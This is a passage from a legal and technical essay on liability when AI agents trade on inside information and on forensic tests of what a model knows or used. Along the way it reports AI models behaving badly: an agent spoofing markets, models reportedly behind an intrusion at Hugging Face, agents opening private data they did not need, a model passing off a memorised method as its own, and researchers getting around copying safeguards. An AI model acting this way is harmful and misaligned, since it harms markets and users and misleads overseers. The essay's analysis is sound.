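Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to be able to treat some AI conduct as intentional, but only for specific legal purposes and after weighing a set of factors. They keep this separate from whether an AI system is a legal person with rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the proposal, the conduct might be attributable to developers, deployers, integrators or users. In the Birch case, a court would still have to choose between the bank and the company that made the model.

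### Is there a gap in criminal law?

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, think that some crimes by AI agents may have no guilty party. They imagine a small firm whose agent trades when the human traders are away. The firm tells the agent to obey securities law, but doesn't know that the agent's material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned spoofing. Spoofing means manipulating the market by placing orders that one intends to cancel. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale.

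The offence carries up to ten years in prison, but no human committed it knowingly, and the firm's staff were negligent at worst. Constitutional limits generally prevent courts from imprisoning people for acts they didn't commit, direct, assist or know about. Prosecuting the firm is also difficult, because its guilt depends on an employee's intent. Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could establish what the agent "intended", even if a court agreed to treat it as an employee.

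They don't expect the gap to be permanent. Prosecutors can turn to civil statutes with lower requirements, and jurors' ideas of what it means to act "knowingly" may change. Legislatures could make negligence enough for some crimes or extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which makes officers strictly liable for certain misdemeanours under food and drug law.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, makes a similar point in *Agentic AI and securities law* (June 2026). He writes that the whole system of securities law depends on attributing conduct to human actors and assessing their intent and control. An example from outside finance came the next month, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were behind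 the intrusion. In September, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asked whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

The incident shows that agents can do serious harm without human instruction. Whether anyone was reckless in giving them the means is a separate question, as it would be with a trading agent. The doctrines of conscious avoidance and recklessness already cover many cases in which staff say they didn't know. The remaining cases are mostly honest mistakes, which the law usually doesn't punish. But an agent can turn one mistake into thousands of trades, with the bank keeping the profits. That seems a better reason to take away the bank's profits than to imprison the engineer.

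No court seems to have had to choose between these positions. Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case in July 2026, and none appears to have followed by early December. The insider-trading cases since July have been about people. In September, federal prosecutors charged two engineers at the brokerage Robinhood with making more than $50,000 each from confidential information they got at work (Law360, *Robinhood Engineers Hit With Crypto-Futures Insider Charges*). In November, a court entered judgment against someone who worked for a company that submits other firms' filings to the SEC and had traded on filings before they became public (InvestmentNews, *Court bars EDGAR filing agent employee after insider trading guilty plea*, 2026).

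According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief has named at least two types of AI fraud that the agency is looking for: using AI to deceive people on social media and failing to properly disclose a company's use of AI. Manabat adds that the SEC has committed itself to traditional insider-trading cases, so a test case may be some way off.

### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine*

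The Singapore contract case *Quoine v B2C2* is a useful comparison. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. In April 2017, after a failure in Quoine's system, B2C2's program exchanged ether for bitcoin at prices that no human seller of bitcoin would have accepted. Quoine wanted the trades undone. Under the law of mistake, a court may set aside a contract if one side knew, or in some cases ought to have known, that the other was making a fundamental mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

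The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked to the programmer's knowledge and intent because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the program's extreme prices, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They decided that he had not, since he had included those prices to deal with rare market events, and they upheld the trades.

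For the judges, it would have been enough for the programmer to foresee the type of mistake, without its details. By analogy, it would be enough for the bank's engineer to know that the agent would read deal papers and trade on them, even if she had never heard of Birch.

The court also considered knowledge acquired between the programming and the contract, including by whoever was running the program. So a supervisor who sees at 10:42 that the agent has opened the memo, and lets it trade at 10:43 in order to profit, couldn't rely on having been unaware of the memo when he set the agent up. Knowledge gained after the trade doesn't count. B2C2's programmer sent an email the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", but Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the email showed only his state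 of mind after he learned of the trades.

Lord Mance, the one judge who dissented, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances as the trades happened. He said any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The equivalent question for Birch is what an honest banker would have done if she had seen the memo and the order side by side, and she would have stopped the trade.

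The majority thought this kind of question "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to let computers make their contracts. That objection is weaker for insider trading, because neither the client who gave the bank the memo nor the shareholders who sold their Birch shares too cheaply had agreed to let a machine trade on the memo.

The majority's approach is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to buy shares when a memo mentions a takeover. The developer trained the weights, and the bank's staff wrote the instructions and connected the folder, so the purchase may not trace back to any one person's decision. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Until it does, *Quoine* is most helpful for judging the choices people did make, such as which files the agent could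 open.

### Both have it

Now suppose a trader has read the memo, puts it in the prompt and follows the model's recommendation to buy Birch. She clearly possesses the information. A use standard also requires that the memo influenced the trade, which it could have done through the recommendation or through her decision to follow it.

A removal test examines only the recommendation. Even if the model recommends Birch just as often without the memo, the trader may have used the memo herself. For instance, she may have ignored the model's nine other recommendations that week and followed this one because she knew about the takeover. If she instead approves every recommendation without reading it, the memo could have affected the trade only through the model, but she knew that the model had the memo.

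A firm is harder to judge when its knowledge is spread among its staff. Suppose a banker knows about the takeover, an engineer knows that the trading agent can search the banker's folder, and a trader knows that the agent is about to buy Birch. None of them knows enough to see the problem, so the question is whether their combined knowledge counts as the bank's.

US courts usually attribute to a firm what its employees know and do within the scope of their jobs, a principle called *respondeat superior*. Perrier describes two ways of deciding whose knowledge counts. Under the identification doctrine, only the knowledge of the firm's "directing mind and will", such as its top executives, counts. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court may add up what different people know. If the bank's executives were unaware of all this, the bank would know nothing relevant under the identification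 doctrine, but it could know all of it under the collective knowledge doctrine.

If employees' knowledge isn't combined, a firm could avoid knowing anything inconvenient by dividing its work into small enough pieces. But combining it could make a firm guilty when every employee involved is innocent. Peterson and Nolette quote *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), in which a federal appeals court said that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

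The two sides are partly talking about different things, knowledge and intent. It can be sensible to decide what information a firm had by adding up facts known to different people, but an intent to deceive can't be assembled from people who each failed to notice the problem. Even if a court pooled the three employees' knowledge to show that the bank possessed the takeover plan, it would still need to find scienter separately.

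Unlimited pooling would also make it almost impossible for a large bank to trade, because it would be treated as knowing all its clients' secrets. Michael and colleagues write that a firm doesn't automatically know everything its employees know. They think courts may sometimes attribute to it the knowledge of people whose jobs are relevant, such as those who handle data, develop models, approve compliance or trade. An agent can make pooling unnecessary by reading the memo and the list of planned trades in one session, which puts both in its context even though no employee has seen both.

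### What awareness could mean for a model

If a court did look at the agent itself, it would have to decide what counts as awareness. The broadest test is access, which logs can often prove, but it covers too much. An agent that can search a million documents isn't aware of them all in any ordinary sense, just as a librarian isn't aware of what every book says.

A more demanding test is whether the system can answer the question "Is anyone about to buy Birch?" Perrier turns this idea into a score for how well a firm knows a fact. For each way of finding the answer, the score is

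s = (1 − e) / (1 + t/τ)

where t is the expected time or other cost, τ is a reference time that depends on the setting, and e is the overall chance of error. The firm's score is the highest that any available method achieves. If it reaches a threshold, the firm counts as knowing the fact.

Suppose the agent takes 10 seconds, and the chances of error are 5% in finding the memo, 4% in writing the answer and 2% in checking it. If these errors are independent, the chance of getting all three steps right is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 89%. With a reference time of 60 seconds, the score is about 0.77. A flawless search through paper files that took three days would score about 0.0002. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank knows about the takeover if it has the agent, but not if it has only the paper files.

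The result depends heavily on the constants, which are not set by any law. With a reference time of 5 seconds, the agent's score falls to 0.30 and the bank no longer "knows". The formula also measures what the bank could have found out, while liability under the SEC's rule depends on what the trader was aware of when she traded. An agent that would have answered correctly may never have run the search. The score is therefore better suited to deciding what a firm ought to have known.

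The narrowest test is whether the model recognised that the information was restricted. It is closest to the SEC's 2022 explanation, under which a person is aware if she knows that information is material and nonpublic. Models can produce text that fits this description. Manabat discusses an experiment in which models that traded on a tip usually acknowledged in their reasoning that the trade was illegal.

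But recognition can depend on something as minor as a header. If the memo isn't marked "confidential," it may look like any other page of figures, and a model trained on it might repeat the takeover plan as if it were public news. A legal test based on recognition would also give banks a reason to prefer models that never comment on where their information came from.

A model's recognition that it has inside information is most useful to an investigator as evidence about the people around the model. If the agent writes in its log that the Birch memo looks like inside information and then trades, that note alone doesn't mean anyone at the bank had a guilty mind. But if the log contains forty such notes and the supervisor switched off the alerts after the third, he will find it hard to claim he didn't know.

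## Establishing that a model possesses the information

Someone has to show that the model had the memo before anyone can argue about whose state of mind counts. Logs usually show whether the model received it through a prompt or a shared store, but an investigator has to infer what the model retained in its weights by examining its answers or internal computations.

### Prompts and searchable stores

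To establish that a prompt contained the information, the bank has to check the text the model received, not just the name of an attached file. Suppose an employee attaches the 40-page Birch memo and the software passes on only the three passages that best match her question. The log shows that she attached the memo, but the sentence about the takeover may never have reached the model.

When the information is in a store, the log should show the text returned as well as which files the agent opened. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) recorded both in a test where agents needed one missing fact to finish a task. For example, to book a ride from an airport, an agent had to find the arrival terminal. It could ask the traveller, check a public flight-tracking page or open the traveller's private account. All three sources gave the same terminal, and the agent saw a description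 of each before choosing. Across five models, agents opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs on average, and in 45% when the user was unavailable.

So a bank can't argue that its agent must have left the memo unread because it didn't need it. The agent also got more from the private account than it was looking for, including passport details. Similarly, an agent that opens the deal folder to look up Birch's registered address may also obtain the takeover plan.

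### Four claims about the weights

When people say that a model has a document "in its weights", they may be making any of four claims. In the Birch case, these would be:

- Training: the developer trained the model on the memo.
- Reproduction: the model can output the memo's text.
- Recall: the model can answer the question "Who is about to buy Birch?"
- Application: the model can draw on the takeover in another task, such as valuing Birch's shares.

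Each claim can be true while the next is false. If the memo appeared once among millions of documents, training on it may have changed the weights too little for the model to reproduce any of it. A model that can continue the memo word for word from its opening line may still fail to name the buyer when asked, just as people who can recite the alphabet hesitate over which letter comes before Q. And a model that names the buyer when asked may still value Birch as if nobody were bidding for it, because nothing in the task refers to the takeover.

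The claims also don't form a strict sequence in which each requires the one before it. A model that was never trained on the memo can still answer the question if its training data included an email in which a banker repeated the plan. An investigator therefore has to decide which claim matters. A copyright owner will usually care about training and reproduction, because her complaint is about copying. In an insider-trading case, whether the model can use information about the coming bid when it recommends shares matters much more than whether it can recite the memo.

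### Proving what went into the training data

The best evidence that a model was trained on particular material is the developer's own record or admission. *KI-Urteil* (laut.de, 2026) reports that the AI music company Suno conceded, in a case the Munich Regional Court decided in July 2026, that it had used "Forever Young" and other songs while developing its model.

A claimant with neither a record nor an admission may be unable to show that a model was trained on its material. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles. The Hungarian court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, where an Advocate General gives the judges independent advice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concluded that nothing supported the allegation about training, but accepted that the Gemini chatbot had presumably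 used the articles in its answers. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that Gemini can collect information from the web while answering. A chatbot that describes an article may have looked it up, so anyone testing the weights should first switch off search, files and saved memory.

#### Membership inference

If the records are missing, an investigator can try to work out from the model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, called this membership inference and trained a separate model to recognise how a target model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and other records. Researchers call the method an attack because it can invade privacy, for instance by showing that someone's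 record was in a hospital's data.

For language models, the usual signal is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a text is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token, and training on a text tends to lower the loss on it. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the loss falls below a set threshold. Newer tests estimate how much more likely the observed loss would be if the text had been in the training data than if it hadn't.

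But a model can also have a low loss on a memo it wasn't trained on, because bankers' memos are full of stock phrases that are easy to predict. The value of the test therefore depends on its false-positive rate, which is how often it would indicate that a model was trained on the memo when it wasn't.

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 of the bank's documents, of which 10 were in the training data, and the test flags 8 of those 10. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the test also flags about 1 of the other 990, so 89% of the flagged documents were in the data. At 5%, it flags about 50 of the other 990, and the share falls to 14%. At 20%, the share falls to 4%. An investigator who doesn't know the false-positive rate therefore can't tell how likely it is that a flagged document was in the data.

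Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know the test's false positive rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would mean training many models without the document and counting how often the test still flags it. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and training that many models would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

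Researchers have tried several substitutes, such as running the test on texts written after the model's knowledge cutoff, which can't have been in its training data. But these texts mention newer events, so the model may predict them worse for that reason alone. Even with perfectly matched texts, the test could fail because training is partly random. Suppose half of all models trained without the Birch memo would happen to predict it well, and the bank's model is one of them. It predicts 1,000 other unseen memos badly, so the investigator reports no false positives in 1,000 tries, even though the true false-positive rate for the Birch memo is 50%.

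Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike. However, this method works only for documents from that short period, and the developer may have collected the relevant source long before the cutoff.

An author could also compare how well a model predicts her published text with how well it predicts drafts she never released. But publishing a book also changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without any Harry Potter books would still predict the real name better, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites mention it. This objection is weaker for a confidential memo, but it still applies because people copy a memo's contents into emails, slides and minutes.

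The argument applies most strongly to outsiders testing someone else's model. A bank that fine-tuned a model itself has the other documents and the settings, and fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. It could repeat the fine-tuning 50 times without the memo and measure how often the test gives a false positive. But a bank with records this complete probably already knows whether the memo was in the data, so the exercise is more useful to an outside examiner who has access to the bank's systems but doesn't trust its list of documents.

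Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found another weakness, which is that the tests often flag texts that closely resemble a training document but weren't in the training data. A defendant could embarrass an auditor who relied on such a test in court by showing how often it makes this mistake. This is a serious flaw in copyright cases, because the claimant owns one particular text. In a takeover case, its seriousness depends on which similar document the model was trained on. If the bank trained its model on an earlier draft of the Birch memo, the model may have the secret anyway. But if the similar document was last year's memo about another company, written from the same template, the flag is no evidence that the model has the secret.

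#### Marker texts

A document's owner can avoid an unknown false-positive rate by planning ahead. Suppose the bank adds a random nine-digit number to the Birch memo. If the bank later suspects that a developer trained on the memo, it measures the model's loss on the true number and on 999 other random numbers put in the same place. If the memo wasn't in the training data, each number is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the true number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first by luck.

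More generally, if the owner picks the marker at random from N possibilities and the test raises an alarm when the marker ranks among the best k, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. Nobody has to train another model to calculate this bound. Zhang and colleagues add that the owner must really choose the marker at random, and that the marker must not influence other documents in the training data. A meaningless string that nobody would quote meets the second condition.

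A marker that ranks first is strong evidence that the developer trained on a copy of the page that contained the marker. It isn't evidence that the model can recall the takeover, so the best place for a marker is right beside the sensitive paragraph. A marker that doesn't stand out is much weaker evidence that the developer didn't train on the page, because the model may have failed to retain nine arbitrary digits or the developer may have removed them when cleaning the data. The test also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

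Watermarks spread the marker through the wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner's writing software uses the green ones slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text also starts to use more green words. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens where a human writer would have produced about 9. A count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. They report that researchers can detect a watermark with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. One memo would be far below that share, so watermarks suit a bank that wants to protect a whole archive.

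### Getting the text back out

A model that outputs a long, distinctive passage of the memo has almost certainly learned it from a copy. Researchers call this extraction. Zhang and colleagues list the usual precautions against false positives: the passage should be long (say 50 tokens, or two to three sentences) and hard to guess, and the prompt should be too short to reveal it. "We look forward to working with you" would not be evidence of extraction, since the model could produce it without having seen the memo.

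*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a book four commercial models would reproduce when given its opening and repeatedly asked to continue. This recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Extraction from Claude and GPT-4.1 first required getting around their safeguards against copying. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may understate how much it had memorised.

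Investigators with access to a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a passage by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, so they don't need to wait for the model to produce it. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books* and found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 42% of the same novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. To reach 50% for a whole passage, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, which is hard to explain by general knowledge of the novel's subject or genre.

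The extraction percentages for popular novels don't apply to a memo, because the novels appear on the web in many copies and quotations, while a developer may have trained on the memo only once. Failing to extract the memo is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't possess its contents.

### What courts and regulators have found in the weights

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether a model contains the works used to train it.

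GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought the Munich case against OpenAI over nine German songs. It showed that ChatGPT would output their lyrics, exactly or with small changes, in response to simple requests, such as asking for the chorus of "Atemlos". Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court considered the lyrics physically fixed in the model because users could get them out again. Comparing the originals with the outputs was enough to convince the judges, even though they didn't know what was in the training data. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words, so its answers vary. The court rightly rejected this argument, because a model that assigns a high probability to each successive word of a song has learned the song.

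In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had decided a week earlier that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model's weights had never stored the photographs and were the product of patterns the model had learned from them during training. She did find limited trade-mark infringement, because some versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermarks.

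Neither decision is final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to laut.de. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable after all. Neither appeal court appears to have ruled by early December. The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon, because Szpunar advised it to treat the questions about training as inadmissible.

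The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA had shown that the model could output particular lyrics. Getty argued that Stability AI would have infringed its copyright by making the model in Britain, but didn't argue that the weights held copies of its photographs. A model can contain nine famous songs without containing millions of photographs. However, the judgments do suggest different tests, because the London court asked what the weights store and the Munich court asked what a user can get out of them.

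Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) defend something close to the Munich approach in *The Files Are in the Computer*. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model. They argue that the model then contains the copy, whatever form it takes. A compressed music file likewise contains a song, even though it doesn't look like one and needs software to turn it into sound. Their argument covers only memorised works, so it doesn't imply that a model contains everything in its training data.

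The test works if the investigator counts only what the model adds to the prompt. A determined user can make a model output almost any text by putting enough of it in the prompt, but that text came from the user. If someone types the first line of the Birch memo and the model supplies the next three pages, the model already had those pages.

European privacy regulators also look at what personal data people can obtain from a model. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. If a model is anonymous, the model itself falls outside data-protection law. To qualify, both the chance of extracting personal data from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and they can ask the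 developer for documents showing how it tested the model.

This is a better starting point for confidential information than the copyright cases, because personal data can be a single fact. Someone's diagnosis is still personal data if a model reveals it in different words. Likewise, a takeover plan is still confidential if the model rewords it. If the bank tested only whether its model repeats the memo word for word, it would miss most of the ways the model could have the secret.

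### Right answers that don't show possession

Suppose an investigator asks the bank's model who is about to buy Birch, and it correctly names a company called Elm. This answer doesn't prove that the model possesses the secret, because it could have inferred the buyer from public facts. Elm may have borrowed heavily last month, lost a bid for Birch's main rival and told shareholders that it wanted to expand into Birch's business. A capable model could put these facts together, as a good analyst would.

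Some authors made a similar mistake when they sued OpenAI, citing ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that the company had trained it on them. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could write such a summary after training only on web pages about the books, such as their Wikipedia entries.

Models can also combine facts from different training documents to reach a conclusion that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. The bank has a good defence if the scattered facts are public, but not if they include confidential records such as the deal team's travel bookings.

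How much a correct answer proves depends on how easily a model without the memo could have given it:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer, if the model learned the memo) / P(answer, if it didn't)

Suppose other evidence suggests a 20% chance that the model learned the memo, or odds of 1 to 4. A model that learned it would name Elm 90% of the time, and a well-informed model that didn't would name Elm 30% of the time. If the model names Elm, the odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Suppose the investigator instead asks for the offer price, and the model gives the memo's exact figure of $41.35. If a model that learned the memo would give that figure 90% of the time, and one that didn't would give it once in 500 attempts, the odds rise 450-fold, to a probability of about 99%.

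Investigators should therefore ask about details that nobody could deduce, such as the exact price, the project's code name or an error that appears only in the memo. They also need a comparison, because without one the 30% and the 1 in 500 are guesses. If the bank fine-tuned the model, the bank can ask the same questions of the version from before fine-tuning. If that version names Elm just as often, the fine-tuned model's answer is no evidence that the memo got into its weights.

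### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

A wrong answer can mislead as well. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more facts in their weights than they express. They defined knowledge through ranking. For a given question, one takes every pair of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer and calculates

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

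If the investigator lists Elm and nine other plausible buyers, and the model scores Elm above six of the nine, K is 6/9, or 67%. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact if K is 1 for every phrasing of the question.

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing "Elm" or of answering "True" when asked whether Elm is the buyer. Internal scores can use the computations between input and output. The researchers obtained internal scores by training a simple classifier on about 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones based on the model's internal activity. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores rank answers clearly better than every external score does.

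The experiment used three fairly small open-weight models and about 1,700 questions on facts that are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which label released a record. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, and the true answer was added if it was missing. Measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with internal scores, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

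If a bank asks its model about Birch 1,000 times and the model never outputs the name Elm, the bank has not shown that the model lacks the information. A model that has learned to refuse such questions may also still have it. If information resurfaces after a developer tries to remove it, that is evidence that the weights still held it.

The method is limited as a forensic tool because the investigator needs access to the model's internals and must already know the right answer. Elm could also rank high internally because it is an obvious buyer. As with spoken answers, the investigator can check for this by running the same test on a version of the model that never had the memo. The 9% figure comes from ordinary facts in small models, so it doesn't show how often a large model fails to reveal a takeover plan it possesses.

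It also seems odd, legally, to say that the bank had the secret at its disposal if the model could never state it under any prompt. But the secret might still affect which shares the model recommends, so hidden knowledge can't be dismissed until someone has tested whether the model uses it.

### Knowing a method and being able to apply it

For trade secrets, the important question is often whether a model can apply what it learned. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a relevant experiment by the research group Epoch AI, although Epoch designed it to test whether AI can do original research. Epoch asked models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models originally tested had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude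 Fable 5.1, probably had, and showed signs of having memorised its details.

Neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the method. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up or say that the technique came from earlier work, but it had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. Owen and Bye conclude that memorisation explained most of Astra's score.

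Suppose SDPO had been a rival's trade secret. Astra's owner could not have shown that the model lacked the secret by pointing out that it failed to reproduce the rival's results, or that its report described a technique of its own. Applying a method takes skill as well as knowledge, and the older Claude Fable 5 didn't match the published score even with the paper's full text in its context. The search for "SDPO" is better evidence of what Astra had than its score or its report.

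## Testing whether information in the prompt changed the output

In version A of the Birch case, the log shows that the memo was in the prompt, so possession is settled. The bank can test whether the memo affected the recommendation by comparing runs with and without it, which is called a removal test. Testing the effect of information in the weights requires other methods.

### How the test works

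Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give a precise version of the test. They asked models trivia questions and added a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that she thought the answer was X. The model answered once with the information and four times without it. They count the information as:

- influential, if the model gave the suggested answer with the information and at most one of the four reruns gave it without;
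- non-influential, if the model didn't give the suggested answer, or if at least three of the reruns gave it anyway;
- unscored, if the model gave the suggested answer and so did exactly two of the reruns.

When asked which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas*, a small open-weight model correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, the model answered "J.R. Ewing", so the suggestion was influential. For a question about how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, the user suggested 32 and the model agreed. It also answered 32 in all four reruns without the suggestion, so the suggestion was non-influential even though the model's answer matched it.

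Four reruns are enough for trivia questions because models answer most of them consistently. Only about 1–6% of the suggestions went unscored, and 97–98% of the labels stayed the same in a simulated fresh set of reruns.

Four reruns are not enough for Birch. Suppose the model would recommend Birch in 40% of runs without the memo. With four reruns, the memo would be labelled influential about 48% of the time, unscored 35% and non-influential 18%, so the label would depend mostly on chance. The bank should do many more runs and report how often the model recommends Birch with and without the memo.

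For the bank, the definition should also count any change in what the model recommends as an effect. Zhou and colleagues classify information as non-influential if it changes the answer but the model doesn't adopt the suggestion. Their definition would miss an agent that reads the Birch memo and buys shares in Birch's closest competitor.

Some effects are harmless, though. If the model recommends Birch in 20 of 50 runs without the memo and in 3 of 50 with it, the memo clearly changed the output. But the model may have avoided Birch because it recognised the memo as inside information, and deciding not to buy isn't insider trading.

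For version A, the test would go like this:

1. Write down which output is at issue and what counts as the same output. "Buy Birch" and "start building a position in Birch" probably match, but "watch Birch" doesn't.
2. Restore the model version, the settings and the whole context.
3. Run the model many times with the memo. If it rarely repeats the original recommendation, either that recommendation was unusual or part of the context is missing.
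4. Delete the memo, along with everything the model wrote after reading it, and run the model the same number of times. Alternate the two kinds of run, because the load on the server can affect the answers.
5. Give the outputs to someone who doesn't know which runs had the memo, and have her classify them.

The first step is harder than it looks. In one of the trivia tests, a user suggested that "raindrops" keep falling in a Burt Bacharach song. In three of the four reruns, the model answered "rain". The automated judge didn't count that as a match, so it labelled the suggestion influential, although the model usually gave nearly the same answer without it.

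In the fourth step, the bank can easily delete too little. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that whatever a model writes becomes part of its context and affects what it writes next. Suppose an agent reads the memo at 10:42, notes at 10:43 that Birch looks attractive "ahead of the bid", and places an order at 10:44. If the bank deletes the memo but keeps the note, the secret is still in the model's context. The bank has to restart the run from just before the memo arrived.

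With an open-weight model, an investigator can sometimes read the probability of each answer directly and skip the repeated runs. Shkolnikov did this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He also showed why a single output is weak evidence of what a model favours. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the model usually gave the true answer a higher probability. This method is less useful for a model that reasons at length before making a recommendation, because the probability of the final word depends on the preceding reasoning.

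### Noninterference

Computer security has a stricter version of the same idea. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for computers that people with different security clearances share. A system satisfies it if nothing the high-clearance users do changes what the low-clearance users can see. For a program with random outputs, such as a language model, the condition becomes

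P(output | public input, secret A) = P(output | public input, secret B)

for every output, every public input and every pair of secrets. "No secret" can be one of the pair.

A removal test checks this equation for one prompt and one pair of cases, with the memo and without it. If the recommendation rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model violates noninterference. If they don't, the model might still violate it on another prompt or with a different memo.

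Noninterference would be too strict as a legal definition of use, because even the faint traces that Fairoze and colleagues found in answers to unrelated requests would violate it. But it is a good goal for someone building a system. If no output can vary with the secret, the system doesn't use the secret under any definition that requires an effect.

### What the difference proves

Suppose the bank runs the model 50 times with the memo and 50 times without. These numbers are invented. The model recommends buying Birch in 46 of 50 runs with the memo (92%) and in 20 of 50 without it (40%). The difference is 52 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

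0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50)

or about 36 to 68 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large. The memo makes this model more likely to recommend Birch.

A court will usually want to know about one recommendation, the one that led to the trade. The model sometimes recommends Birch without the memo, so this could have been one of those times. As with the removal test on Birch in the discussion of the legal standards, the two rates limit the probability that the memo was necessary. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the general bounds. If p₁ is the rate with the memo and p₀ the rate without it, then

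(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Here the bounds are 0.52/0.92 and 0.60/0.92, so there is a 57% to 65% chance that the model would not have made this recommendation without the memo.

More runs won't close the gap between the bounds, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the memo. Reusing the same random numbers doesn't help either. The software uses each random number to pick a token from a list of probabilities, and the memo changes those probabilities. The details of the sampling code, rather than anything about Birch, therefore determine which run without the memo corresponds to a particular run with it.

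With bounds of 57% and 65%, the SEC could meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", even if the court required the memo to be a necessary cause. But the bounds are estimates, and with only 50 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the lower bound goes from about 38% to 69%. With 500 runs in each condition and the same rates, it would go from about 51% to 61%. Runs cost little compared with litigation, so the parties should do 500 in each condition.

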